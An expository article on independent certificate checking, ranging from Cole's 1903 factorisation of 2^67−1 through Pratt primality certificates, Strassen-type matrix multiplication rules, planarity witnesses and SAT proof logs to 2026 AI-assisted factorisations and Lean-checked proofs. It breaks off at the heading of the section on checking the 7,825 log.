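# Independent certificate checking: accepting an answer without trusting how it was found

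## What a certificate is and why it makes the search irrelevant

Independent certificate checking is a way to confirm that an answer is correct without relying on the person or machine that produced it. The answer comes with extra data, called a certificate, which a simple procedure uses to confirm the answer. Mathematicians and computer scientists use this method when answers are hard to find but comparatively easy to confirm. Examples range from a multiplication on a blackboard to the computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

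A factorisation from 1903 needs nothing beyond school arithmetic. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which he believed 2^n − 1 to be prime, that is, divisible only by 1 and itself. The list included 67. The mathematician Édouard Lucas later announced that his calculations pointed the other way, but Lucas's method could only show that a number has divisors, without producing any. The divisors came from Frank Nelson Cole, in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903):

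2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Written out, the left-hand side is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit products and many additions, so a careful person with a pencil can confirm the result in well under an hour.

Finding the factors was harder. Cole began with a table of "quadratic remainders" of the number, which are values that differ from a perfect square by a multiple of the number. Each one rules out about half of all candidate divisors, so twenty-four of them would cut sixteen million candidates down to one or two. Cole sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers this way and found nothing, because the smaller factor is about twelve times that limit. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², which factors as (x − y)(x + y). Divisibility conditions restricted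 x to values of the form 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384. More sifting left k = 287, which gives x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, and the two factors are x − y and x + y.

It is uncertain how long Cole took to find the factors. The mathematician and popular writer Eric Temple Bell reported that Cole said it took "three years of Sundays". Bell also described a lecture at which Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied the two factors beside it, and sat down to applause without having spoken a word. Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, a history of such computations, finds no source for the three years except Bell, and no mention of the silence or the applause in the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. How long the search took may matter to historians, but nobody needs to know it to check that the factorisation is right.

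### The parts of the arrangement

Cole, with his tables and guesses, was the *generator*, which is whatever produces the answer and the certificate, whether a person, a program or an AI model. The two factors are the *certificate*, data supplied with an answer that lets someone else confirm it without repeating the search. Long multiplication is the *checker*, the procedure that accepts or rejects a certificate.

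A checker has *soundness* if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A sound checker may still reject a good certificate, for instance over a formatting slip, which is only an inconvenience. It may even accept a certificate that breaks the rules of its own format, provided the evidence still establishes the claim. *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, by Chihani, Miller and Renaud, describes a checker that accepts some arguments that are not strictly correct instances of resolution, a standard technique of automated proof. When it accepts one, a user can conclude that the formula is a theorem, but not that the argument was proper resolution.

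The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. For Cole's product, it consists of the rules of multiplication, the correct digits of 2^67 − 1 and the care of the person doing the multiplication. Using a computer for the multiplication enlarges the trusted base. Chihani and colleagues list printers, parsers, compilers, garbage collectors (the routines that recycle a program's memory) and the processor as parts of their own checker's trusted base.

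The generator is not in that inventory, which is why the method is useful. Establishing that a generator is reliable would, for a program that searches for proofs, mean proving the program correct. Chihani and colleagues think this is hard and probably undesirable, because such programs keep changing and often contain experimental ideas that nobody has yet shown to be correct. They propose checking each of the program's outputs instead. The argument seems even stronger for a generator such as a large neural network, whose workings nobody can determine by reading its code.

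### Short certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of the idea. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer about some input x, such as "does this number have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" The question belongs to the class NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") if there are a checking program V and a polynomial p such that, for every x,

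the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a w, of length at most p(|x|), for which V(x, w) accepts.

Here |x| is the length of x, w is the certificate, and V must run in time polynomial in |x|, meaning at most some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. Read from left to right, the condition guarantees that every "yes" has a short certificate. The right-to-left direction is soundness, meaning that if the true answer is "no", V rejects every w, no matter how it was chosen.

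Length here means the number of digits, which is 21 for Cole's number, rather than the number's far larger value. The time needed for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, while trying divisors one after another can take several times longer with each added digit.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example in which someone at Meta must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and Fortnow knows of no method that does significantly better. But given a list of 300 names, a short program can look up all 44,850 pairs and confirm that each pair are friends. This check is the same whether the list came from a brilliant algorithm or a lucky guess.

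The P versus NP problem is whether searching is harder than checking in general. P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. The problem was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but points out that a proof that they are equal might change little in practice if the algorithm it supplied were too slow to run.

Suppose Facebook contains no such group of 300. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this briefly, because the proof must show that every possible w fails, whereas a "yes" needs only one w that works. A list of all the failures would be far too long. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. Some questions belong to both NP and coNP. Nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate for "no" for the 300 friends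 problem, or for any of the tens of thousands of problems equivalent to it. If one of these problems had such certificates, every problem in NP would.

Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP are different classes, but nobody has proved it. A proof would be a major result because it would also show that P and NP differ. If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, because swapping the yes and no outputs of a polynomial-time program gives a polynomial-time program for the opposite question.

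A "no" can still take less time to reach than it seemed until recently. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, given n variables that can each be true or false. A satisfying assignment is a certificate for "yes". For "no", the crude method runs through all 2^n assignments, and many researchers had assumed that any method must take time exponential in n. OpenAI refuted that assumption in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm takes time of about 2 raised to a constant multiple of n·log log n / √(log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A complete record of its run would in principle certify a "no", but the record's length would still outgrow every polynomial, so for large n it would be far longer than a certificate for "yes". SAT solvers, the programs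 people actually use on such formulas, write their own record, called a proof log, which can be short or enormous depending on the formula.

### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to a claim, including the hunches, dead ends and luck, from the context of justification, which is the case for believing it. He held that the theory of knowledge deals only with justification. Later philosophers have doubted that the two can be separated so cleanly in real science.

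A certificate lets a reader check an answer without assessing how it was found. Part of Cole's failed sift rested on his "presumption" that −23 was not among the quadratic remainders, and he took the number to have exactly two prime factors partly because of Lucas's announcement. A referee assessing the search would have to worry about both assumptions, but a reader who multiplies the factors can ignore them, because no mistake in the search could make the wrong factors give the right product. By contrast, a statistical result that would arise by chance one time in thirty is decent evidence if the researcher ran a single test, but close to worthless if the researcher ran forty and reported the best.

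Lucas's announcement, by comparison, covered two numbers, 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1, and his calculations indicated that both are composite. The first is, but the second is prime, and Mersenne had mistakenly left it off his list. Lucas was a first-rate number theorist using a good method, but readers had only his reputation as evidence. Because it supported both verdicts equally, they couldn't tell which was correct without redoing the calculations.

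Certificates have a drawback that is easy to miss in the blackboard story. Multiplying the factors doesn't show how to factor the next number. Cole's printed paper is almost entirely about method and gives the factorisation in its last line. A mathematician would probably learn more from the pages before it, even though the truth of the result depends only on that line.

### Proofs as certificates

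Most mathematical claims can't be checked by multiplying two factors, but they can have proofs, and a proof written in full detail is also a certificate. Stepan Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) gives the definition of a formal proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A formal proof is a sequence of statements, ending with the theorem, in which each statement is either an axiom from a fixed list or follows from two earlier statements by the rule that A and "A implies B" give B. Checking a proof takes no mathematical insight, only a comparison of each line with the axioms and the lines above it. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language by a person or an AI. Leonardo de Moura began one of them, Lean, at Microsoft in 2013 to prove programs correct. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts how, in September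 2026, Lean checked OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, called its kernel, can be quite small.

The question "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most so many symbols?" is also in NP, because the proof itself is a certificate for a "yes" answer. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that if P equalled NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. AI systems now find some such proofs without relying on P equalling NP, and checking them works the same way as checking a human proof.

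### Three conditions

An accepted certificate settles a question only under three conditions, and each of them can fail while the other two hold.

The checked statement must be the intended one. Multiplying Cole's factors confirms that they have the stated product but not that they are prime, so it does not prove a complete prime factorisation. A mismatch is harder to spot with theorems, because someone must first translate the claim into the checker's language. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about this translation, because Lean may correctly verify a theorem that differs from the one people had in mind. A more careful checker would not catch the error, since it has only the formal version.

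The checker and everything in its trusted base must be sound. This is easy to ensure for multiplication but takes considerable work for a program that handles millions of lines of logic. Trusting the checker differs from trusting the generator because people can examine one small checker for years and then use it on answers from any source. However, an error in the checker puts every answer it has accepted in doubt.

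There must also be a certificate small enough that somebody can write it down, store it, send it and run the checker to the end. "Short" in the sense of complexity theory is only a rough guide to this, because a polynomial can be huge and an exponential can be manageable for a small input. Formal proofs are nearly always too long for people to check with confidence, according to Chihani and colleagues, and in some settings they are awkward even for machines to store and transmit. One remedy is to leave routine calculations out of the certificate and have the checker redo them. This shrinks the certificate, but the checker must then be able to run those calculations, and the software that runs them becomes part of the trusted base.

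## Factoring, matrix multiplication and planar graphs: answers with short certificates

Cole's number has 21 digits, but multiplying the factors works just as well as a check for numbers more than ten times as long. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers that were each the product of two large secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The challenge was a way to gauge the strength of RSA encryption, which would fail if factoring were easy. Cook (2026) points out in *New RSA number factored* that the names on the list are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, so it is smaller than RSA-896, which has 896 bits.

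### Two records in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a string of 130 digits on X with the words "divides RSA-260". The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since 2020. Lu's post was a complete certificate, since anyone could divide RSA-260 by the posted number and get the other factor. Multiplying the two factors by hand would take 16,900 single-digit products, compared with 108 for Cole's, but a computer does it in an instant. A reader can check the last three digits on paper. The factors that Cook prints end in 581 and 379, whose product is 220,199, and RSA-260 ends in 199.

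For six days the public did not know how Lu had found the factor. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* treated that as a probable joke, reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, and presumed that Lu had essentially picked primes at random and tried each one. That can't be right, because there are around 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits. But the article was right that one division would confirm the result.

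Lu published a technical account on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's summary of it, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu ran a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, on graphics processors (GPUs). The sieve is distantly related to Cole's method, which looked for two squares whose difference was the number N itself. The sieve instead looks for two squares, x² and y², whose difference is any multiple of N, and there are far more of those. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and if it divides neither bracket on its own, the greatest common divisor of N and x − y is a proper factor of N. To build the squares, Lu's programs collected 13.85 billion partial results, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and combined them by solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped write and tune the GPU code. The whole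 computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000.

Sixteen days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's AI model, Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The GPUs were idle machines, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), consists of a single sentence followed by the number and its two 135-digit factors. Unlike Cole's paper, it gives no method, but the factors are enough to confirm the factorisation. On 1 December, 896 bits was still the public record, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which also lists RSA-270, one bit shorter, among the numbers factored that year.

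Multiplying the factors doesn't show that an AI agent did the work or what the work cost. Readers have only Lu and Weis's word for that. The multiplication also doesn't show how long current encryption keys will last. Cook estimates that factoring a 2048-bit key, the minimum that experts now recommend, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260, but adds that this figure depends on many assumptions, such as nobody finding a better algorithm.

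### Proving that a number is prime

As with Cole's number, multiplying the factors does not show that they are prime. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online catalogue of primes, lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as prime. Anyone who accepts RSA Security's word that RSA-260 is a product of exactly two primes can infer this, because a number has only one prime factorisation. Without that assurance, a proof is needed, and a 130-digit number has far too many possible divisors to try them all.

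Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, showed that a short proof always exists. It uses a test that goes back to Édouard Lucas. Write x ≡ y (mod n) when x and y leave the same remainder on division by n. Then n is prime if some base a satisfies both of these conditions:

- a^(n−1) ≡ 1 (mod n);
- a^((n−1)/q) ≢ 1 (mod n) for every prime q that divides n − 1.

For n = 47, the certificate gives the base 5 and the factorisation 46 = 2 · 23. The checker must compute 5^46, 5^(46/2) = 5^23 and 5^(46/23) = 5^2, keeping only remainders modulo 47. Repeated squaring quickly gives 5^2 ≡ 25, 5^4 ≡ 14, 5^8 ≡ 8 and 5^16 ≡ 17. Since 23 = 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, 5^23 has the same remainder as 17 · 14 · 25 · 5 = 29,750, which is 46. Since 46 ≡ −1, squaring it gives 5^46 ≡ 1. The remainders of 5^23 and 5^2 are 46 and 25, so neither is 1, as required.

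The check relied on 23 being prime, so the certificate must also prove that 23 is prime, and then that 11 and 5 are, though 2 needs no test.

| n | Base | n − 1 | Must not be 1 | Must be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 2 · 23 | 5^23 ≡ 46, 5^2 ≡ 25 | 5^46 ≡ 1 |
| 23 | 5 | 2 · 11 | 5^11 ≡ 22, 5^2 ≡ 2 | 5^22 ≡ 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 · 5 | 2^5 ≡ 10, 2^2 ≡ 4 | 2^10 ≡ 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 · 2 | 2^2 ≡ 4 | 2^4 ≡ 1 |

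Passing the test proves that 47 is prime. Let k be the smallest positive exponent with 5^k ≡ 1 (mod 47). The remainders of the powers of 5 repeat every k steps, and 5^46 leaves remainder 1, so k divides 46 and must be 1, 2, 23 or 46. If k were 1 or 2, 5^2 would leave remainder 1, and if k were 23, 5^23 would. Neither does, so k is 46, and the first 46 powers of 5 leave 46 different remainders. None of these shares a factor greater than 1 with 47, because that factor would divide both 5^46 and 5^46 − 1, which differ by 1. This excludes 0, so the remainders are the numbers 1 to 46 in some order, and no number from 2 to 46 divides 47.

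Leaving out the smaller certificates would make the checker unsound. Suppose someone falsely claims that 15 is prime, using base 4 and listing 14 as the only prime factor of 14. The checker finds that 4^14 ≡ 1 (mod 15) and that 4^(14/14) = 4, which is not 1, so both conditions seem to hold. The checker catches the false claim only if it requires a certificate that 14 is prime. With the true prime factors, 2 and 7, base 4 fails the test because 4^(14/7) = 16 ≡ 1 (mod 15).

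Pratt wrote these certificates as formal proofs with one axiom and two rules, and showed that a prime p needs no more than about 4 · log₂ p lines. The proof for 47 takes 18 lines, and a 130-digit prime would need at most about 1,700. Finding a certificate can be much harder than checking it, because the generator has to factor p − 1. Pratt remarked that the primes were almost the only known set for which membership and non-membership both had short proofs but no easy way to find those proofs was known. This stopped being true of the primes in 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a polynomial-time primality test that needs no certificate.

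A checker's rules can also be proved correct. In *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (2013), Wimmer and Noschinski used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that Pratt's system certifies every prime and no other number. A 2024 update added a command for checking certificates in bulk, along with verified certificates for primes from two published cryptographic standards.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

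A certificate can also establish a general rule rather than a fact about one number. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B, the school method computes each entry of the result C from a row of A and a column of B. The top left entry, for example, is c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21. With two multiplications for each of four entries, that makes eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a rule that needs only seven:

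- m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The entries of C are then c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7, c12 = m3 + m5, c21 = m2 + m4 and c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6.

It is hard to guess how anyone would think of this, but checking it takes only school algebra. Multiplying out the four products in c11 gives:

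- m1 = a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22
- m4 = a22·b21 − a22·b11
- −m5 = −a11·b22 − a12·b22
- m7 = a12·b21 + a12·b22 − a22·b21 − a22·b22

In the sum, a11·b22, a22·b11, a22·b22, a22·b21 and a12·b22 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave a11·b11 + a12·b21, as required. The other three entries work out the same way. Because this is an identity between formulas, it holds for all numbers, which testing on examples would not show.

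The expansion never changes the order of an a and a b, so the entries can themselves be matrices, for which x·y and y·x generally differ. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's rule to the blocks, cut those again, and so on. The number of operations for n×n matrices then grows roughly as n^2.81 (the exponent is log₂ 7) instead of n^3.

Applying the rule twice multiplies 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a rule with 48, for matrices of complex numbers, which its AlphaEvolve system had found by a learned search. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues describe how language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the system builds on the best versions. Here the program was itself a numerical search for multiplication rules. Checking the rule doesn't require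 trusting any part of that process. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the 16 entries of A by a weighted sum of the 16 entries of B, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the 48 products. These 2,304 weights are the certificate. The checker expands the products and compares all 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. The 64 that belong to the true product must equal 1 and the rest must equal 0, with no allowance for rounding.

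The expansion proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 47 are too few. For 2×2 matrices, Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that no rule of this kind uses fewer than seven. For 4×4 matrices, a 2003 theorem of Markus Bläser shows only that at least 34 are needed.

Nor can the expansion show that the rule is new. Google DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years, and readers soon objected that Abraham Waksman had multiplied 4×4 matrices with 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman built on an identity that Winograd had published two years earlier:

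x1·y1 + x2·y2 = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) − x1·x2 − y1·y2

The right-hand side has more multiplications, but x1·x2 depends only on a row of A and y1·y2 only on a column of B, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. The identity requires that x2·y2 = y2·x2, which is true of complex numbers but generally false for matrices. Waksman's rule therefore works on 4×4 matrices of numbers but, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can't be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve's record stands if only rules that work on blocks count, but not if the competition is simply for the fewest multiplications of complex numbers. The kind of arithmetic matters even among block rules, because DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a rule with 47 multiplications in 2022 for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The 2,304 weights therefore can't establish priority, which requires a precise description of the competition and a search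 of the literature.

A claim that no better method exists needs a proof that covers every possible method. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of this kind for the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest ω for which very large n×n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the company had published a faster method in October, and that the November paper added the proof that no method can do better, making the exponent exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2. The certificate is a formal proof in Lean whose steps together rule out all faster methods, since such a result can't be checked by expanding a single formula.

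Even the new theorem leaves the 4×4 question open. A block rule that uses m multiplications for 4×4 matrices gives an exponent of log₄ m, so the theorem requires m to be at least 4^(9/4), or about 22.6, and therefore at least 23. Bläser's theorem already gave a stronger bound.

### Planar graphs and programs that return witnesses

Unlike the publicly announced answers discussed so far, most answers come from ordinary software, which usually returns a result without evidence that it is correct. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher ran into this problem with LEDA, a library of algorithms they had begun in the late 1980s. One of its functions tested whether a graph is planar. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. It is planar if it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any edges crossing. In the early 1990s, a user sent Mehlhorn and Näher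 a graph that the function had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed.

The drawing was a certificate, and it proved the program wrong, even though experts had written it using a well-studied algorithm. Mehlhorn and Näher fixed the bug, but they also concluded that a question this complicated needed more than a yes or no answer. They changed the function to justify each answer with a *witness*, their word for a certificate.

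The witness for "planar" is a drawing in a form that a program can read, namely a list, for each vertex, of its neighbours in clockwise order. To check it, the program walks along an edge, and on reaching a vertex leaves by the next edge in that vertex's list, until it is back where it started. Each such tour goes round one face, a region that the edges enclose, or the region outside them all. When the walks have used every edge once in each direction, the program counts the faces and applies Euler's formula. For a connected graph with V vertices, E edges and F faces, the lists describe a drawing without crossings exactly when

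V − E + F = 2.

Suppose four vertices are all joined to one another, with vertex 4 inside the triangle 1, 2, 3. The clockwise lists are 2, 4, 3 at vertex 1; 3, 4, 1 at vertex 2; 1, 4, 2 at vertex 3; and 1, 2, 3 at vertex 4. A walk from 1 to 2 continues to 3 and back to 1, and the remaining walks trace three more triangles. Vertices minus edges plus walks is 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, so the checker accepts. If the list at vertex 4 is 1, 3, 2 instead, the walks are one triangle and one tour of nine steps, which gives 4 − 6 + 2 = 0. The checker rejects that witness even though the graph is planar, because the lists now describe a drawing on the surface of a ring.

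For the answer "non-planar", the program must show that the graph can't be drawn without crossings. It can do this using two small graphs, K5 and K3,3. K5 has five vertices, all joined to one another. K3,3 has two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to all three in the other group. If K5 had a drawing without crossings, its 5 vertices and 10 edges would require 7 faces by Euler's formula. But every face has at least three sides, and the 10 edges have only 20 sides, two per edge, which is enough for at most 6 faces. K3,3 has 6 vertices and 9 edges, so it would need 5 faces. Each face would have at least four sides, since vertices in the same group are never joined, and 18 sides are enough for only 4 faces.

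A graph that contains K5 or K3,3 can't be planar, even if extra vertices sit along the edges. The witness is a list of the edges that form the K5 or K3,3. The checker confirms that those edges are in the graph, removes the extra vertices, and compares the result with the two patterns. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar graph contains one of them in this way, so a witness always exists. Users don't need to know his theorem to accept a witness, because the counting argument is enough to show that neither pattern can be drawn without crossings.

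One simple way to find the witness is to delete edges one at a time, rerun the planarity test after each deletion, and put back any edge whose removal makes the graph planar. With the faulty test, this could have left any sort of graph except a K5 or a K3,3, because the user's graph was planar. The checker would therefore have exposed the wrong answer immediately.

Ross McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Pascal Schweitzer developed the general idea in *Certifying algorithms* in 2011. Given an input x, a certifying algorithm returns a witness w along with the usual output y, and a separate checker decides whether w proves that y is correct for x. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that the program is correct, since it covers only the outputs that someone has checked. But it is easier to establish, because the checker is usually much shorter than the program.

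Some of these witnesses do prove that an answer is the best possible. Euclid's algorithm gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and two divisions confirm that 21 divides both. An extended version of the algorithm also returns the multipliers −3 and 7, which show that no larger number does. Since 1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21, any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The weights for AlphaEvolve's rule include no such proof, so they certify that the rule works but not that it is the shortest.

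McConnell and colleagues also proved that, in principle, every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a certifying version that is about as fast. Their general construction returns the program's text, its correctness proof and a record of the run. This witness is valid but rarely convenient, so finding one as simple as a drawing or a pair of multipliers usually takes new mathematics for each problem.

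## The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem: checking a 200-terabyte solver log

Problems that can be translated into logical formulas don't each need a new kind of witness. SAT solvers work on such formulas, and their proof logs have much the same form whatever the formula is about. In 2016, one such log settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, an open question about whole numbers.

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem was to find how large n can be if the numbers from 1 to n are split into two sets and neither set may contain a whole triple. Up to n = 12 this is easy, because the only triples are 3, 4, 5 and 6, 8, 10, so we can put 5 and 10 in one set and everything else in the other. Larger ranges contain many triples that share numbers. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for a proof that such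 a split eventually becomes impossible, and the best split known before 2016 covered the numbers up to 7,664.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers 1 to 7,824 have such a split and the numbers 1 to 7,825 do not. Larger ranges have none either, since any split of them would include a split of 1 to 7,825. The computation took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. The log for 7,825 filled almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression.

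### Turning the question into a formula

SAT is short for satisfiability. Every variable in a SAT formula is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable x or its negation ¬x, and a *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or", written ∨. An assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true.

Heule and colleagues used one variable for each number, true if the number is in the first set and false if it is in the second. Each triple then gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

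(x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5) and (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5)

The left clause is false only if all three numbers are in the second set, and the right clause only if all three are in the first. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. It has 6,494 variables, because the other numbers are not in any triple.

For 7,824, the certificate is the split itself. A program can confirm in about a second that no triple lies entirely in one set. For 7,825, there are 2^6494 assignments to rule out, and the answer "unsatisfiable" isn't enough on its own because a solver with a bug could print it too.

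Heule and colleagues did find a partial explanation. Because the two sets are interchangeable, one may assume that 2,520 is in the first. Every valid split of 1 to 7,824 then has 5,180 and 5,865 in the first set, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 completes a triple wherever it goes. Anyone can check the arithmetic. The catch is the word "every", which makes a claim about all the valid splits of 1 to 7,824 and is no easier to confirm by inspection than the original "no".

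### How a checker tests a learned clause

A solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. The simplest kind of log lists these learned clauses in order. The checker ignores the guesses and only confirms that each learned clause follows from the clauses before it.

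Both programs work out consequences by *unit propagation*. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. That may leave another clause with a single unassigned literal and the rest false, so the process repeats until nothing more follows or all the literals in some clause are false, which is a contradiction.

Take a formula with four clauses:

1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
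3. ¬a ∨ c
4. ¬a ∨ ¬c

Suppose the log contains two lines, the clause a and then the empty clause. No assignment can satisfy the empty clause because it has no literals, so a valid log that reaches it proves the formula unsatisfiable.

To test the clause a, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both literals in clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so a is true in every satisfying assignment, and the checker adds it as clause 5. Testing the empty clause requires no assumption. Clause 5 makes a true, and clause 3 then forces c to be true. This makes both literals in clause 4 false, so the formula has no solution.

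This test is called *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. For a longer clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and then propagates. If this leads to a contradiction, every assignment that satisfies the existing clauses also satisfies the new one.

The line for a is essential. Without it, every clause still has two unassigned literals, so unit propagation has nowhere to start, and the checker would reject a log that went straight to the empty clause. The formula would still be unsatisfiable, but the checker does no searching, so the solver has to supply the intermediate steps.

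### Steps that lose solutions, deletions and hints

RUP accepts only clauses that follow from the earlier ones, but solvers also use shortcuts that discard solutions. For example, putting 2,520 in the first set discards half of all possible splits. Such a step is safe if a formula that had a solution still has one afterwards. The *resolution asymmetric tautology* (RAT) test checks this property.

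Let C be the new clause and x one of its literals, called the pivot. The checker finds every existing clause D that contains ¬x. For each D, it removes ¬x, combines the remaining literals with C, and confirms by RUP that the resulting clause follows from the existing clauses.

Heule and colleagues leave the proof that this is enough as an exercise. Suppose an assignment satisfies the existing clauses but not C. Then all the literals of C are false, including x. Flipping the value of x's variable makes x true, and therefore C. The only clauses this could make false are those containing ¬x. Let D be any such clause. Its combined clause was true before the flip, and all the literals of C were false, so D contained a true literal other than ¬x. The flip doesn't change that literal, so D is still true. The changed assignment therefore satisfies every clause.

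The test also lets a solver introduce abbreviations. To make a new variable x stand for "a and b", the solver adds the clauses x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, ¬x ∨ a and ¬x ∨ b. The first passes with pivot x because no clause contains ¬x yet. For ¬x ∨ a, with pivot ¬x, the only clause to combine it with is x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, and the result is always true because it contains both a and ¬a. ¬x ∨ b passes in the same way. Justifying the choice for 2,520 takes more work, and Heule and colleagues call it "tricky".

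RAT steps take more work to check than RUP steps. The checker must find every clause that contains the negated pivot, and missing one could make the checker unsound. A RAT clause also doesn't have to follow from the original formula, so the order of the log matters. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a checker that tests many lines of a RUP-only log at the same time, but switches to checking them in order if it finds a RAT step.

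A log can also include instructions to delete clauses. Removing a clause can only add solutions, so it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and the checker accepts deletions without any test. Deletions save memory and shorten later propagations. But the checker must track exactly which clauses remain, because some RAT steps are valid only after a particular clause has been deleted. DRAT, the format that combines RAT steps with deletions, became the standard for proof logs.

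DRAT logs are easy for solvers to write but slow to check, because the log doesn't identify the clauses that produce the contradiction. The checker may have to propagate through thousands of clauses to confirm one line. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced a format called LRAT, in which every line lists the clauses it needs, in the order in which the checker should use them. With a, b and c numbered 1, 2 and 3, the LRAT log for the four-clause example is:

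5 1 0 1 2 0  
6 0 5 3 4 0

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only literal 1, and gives clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The last line adds clause 6, which is empty, and gives clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. A zero marks the end of each list. For a RAT step, the hints must cover every clause that contains the negated pivot.

Hints make the log longer. A separate program such as drat-trim usually finds and writes them, and the final checker only follows them. Nobody needs to trust drat-trim for this, because a useless hint leads to no contradiction and the check fails. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking proof logs took roughly as long as solving, but that LRAT checking was much faster.

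### Checking the log for 7,825

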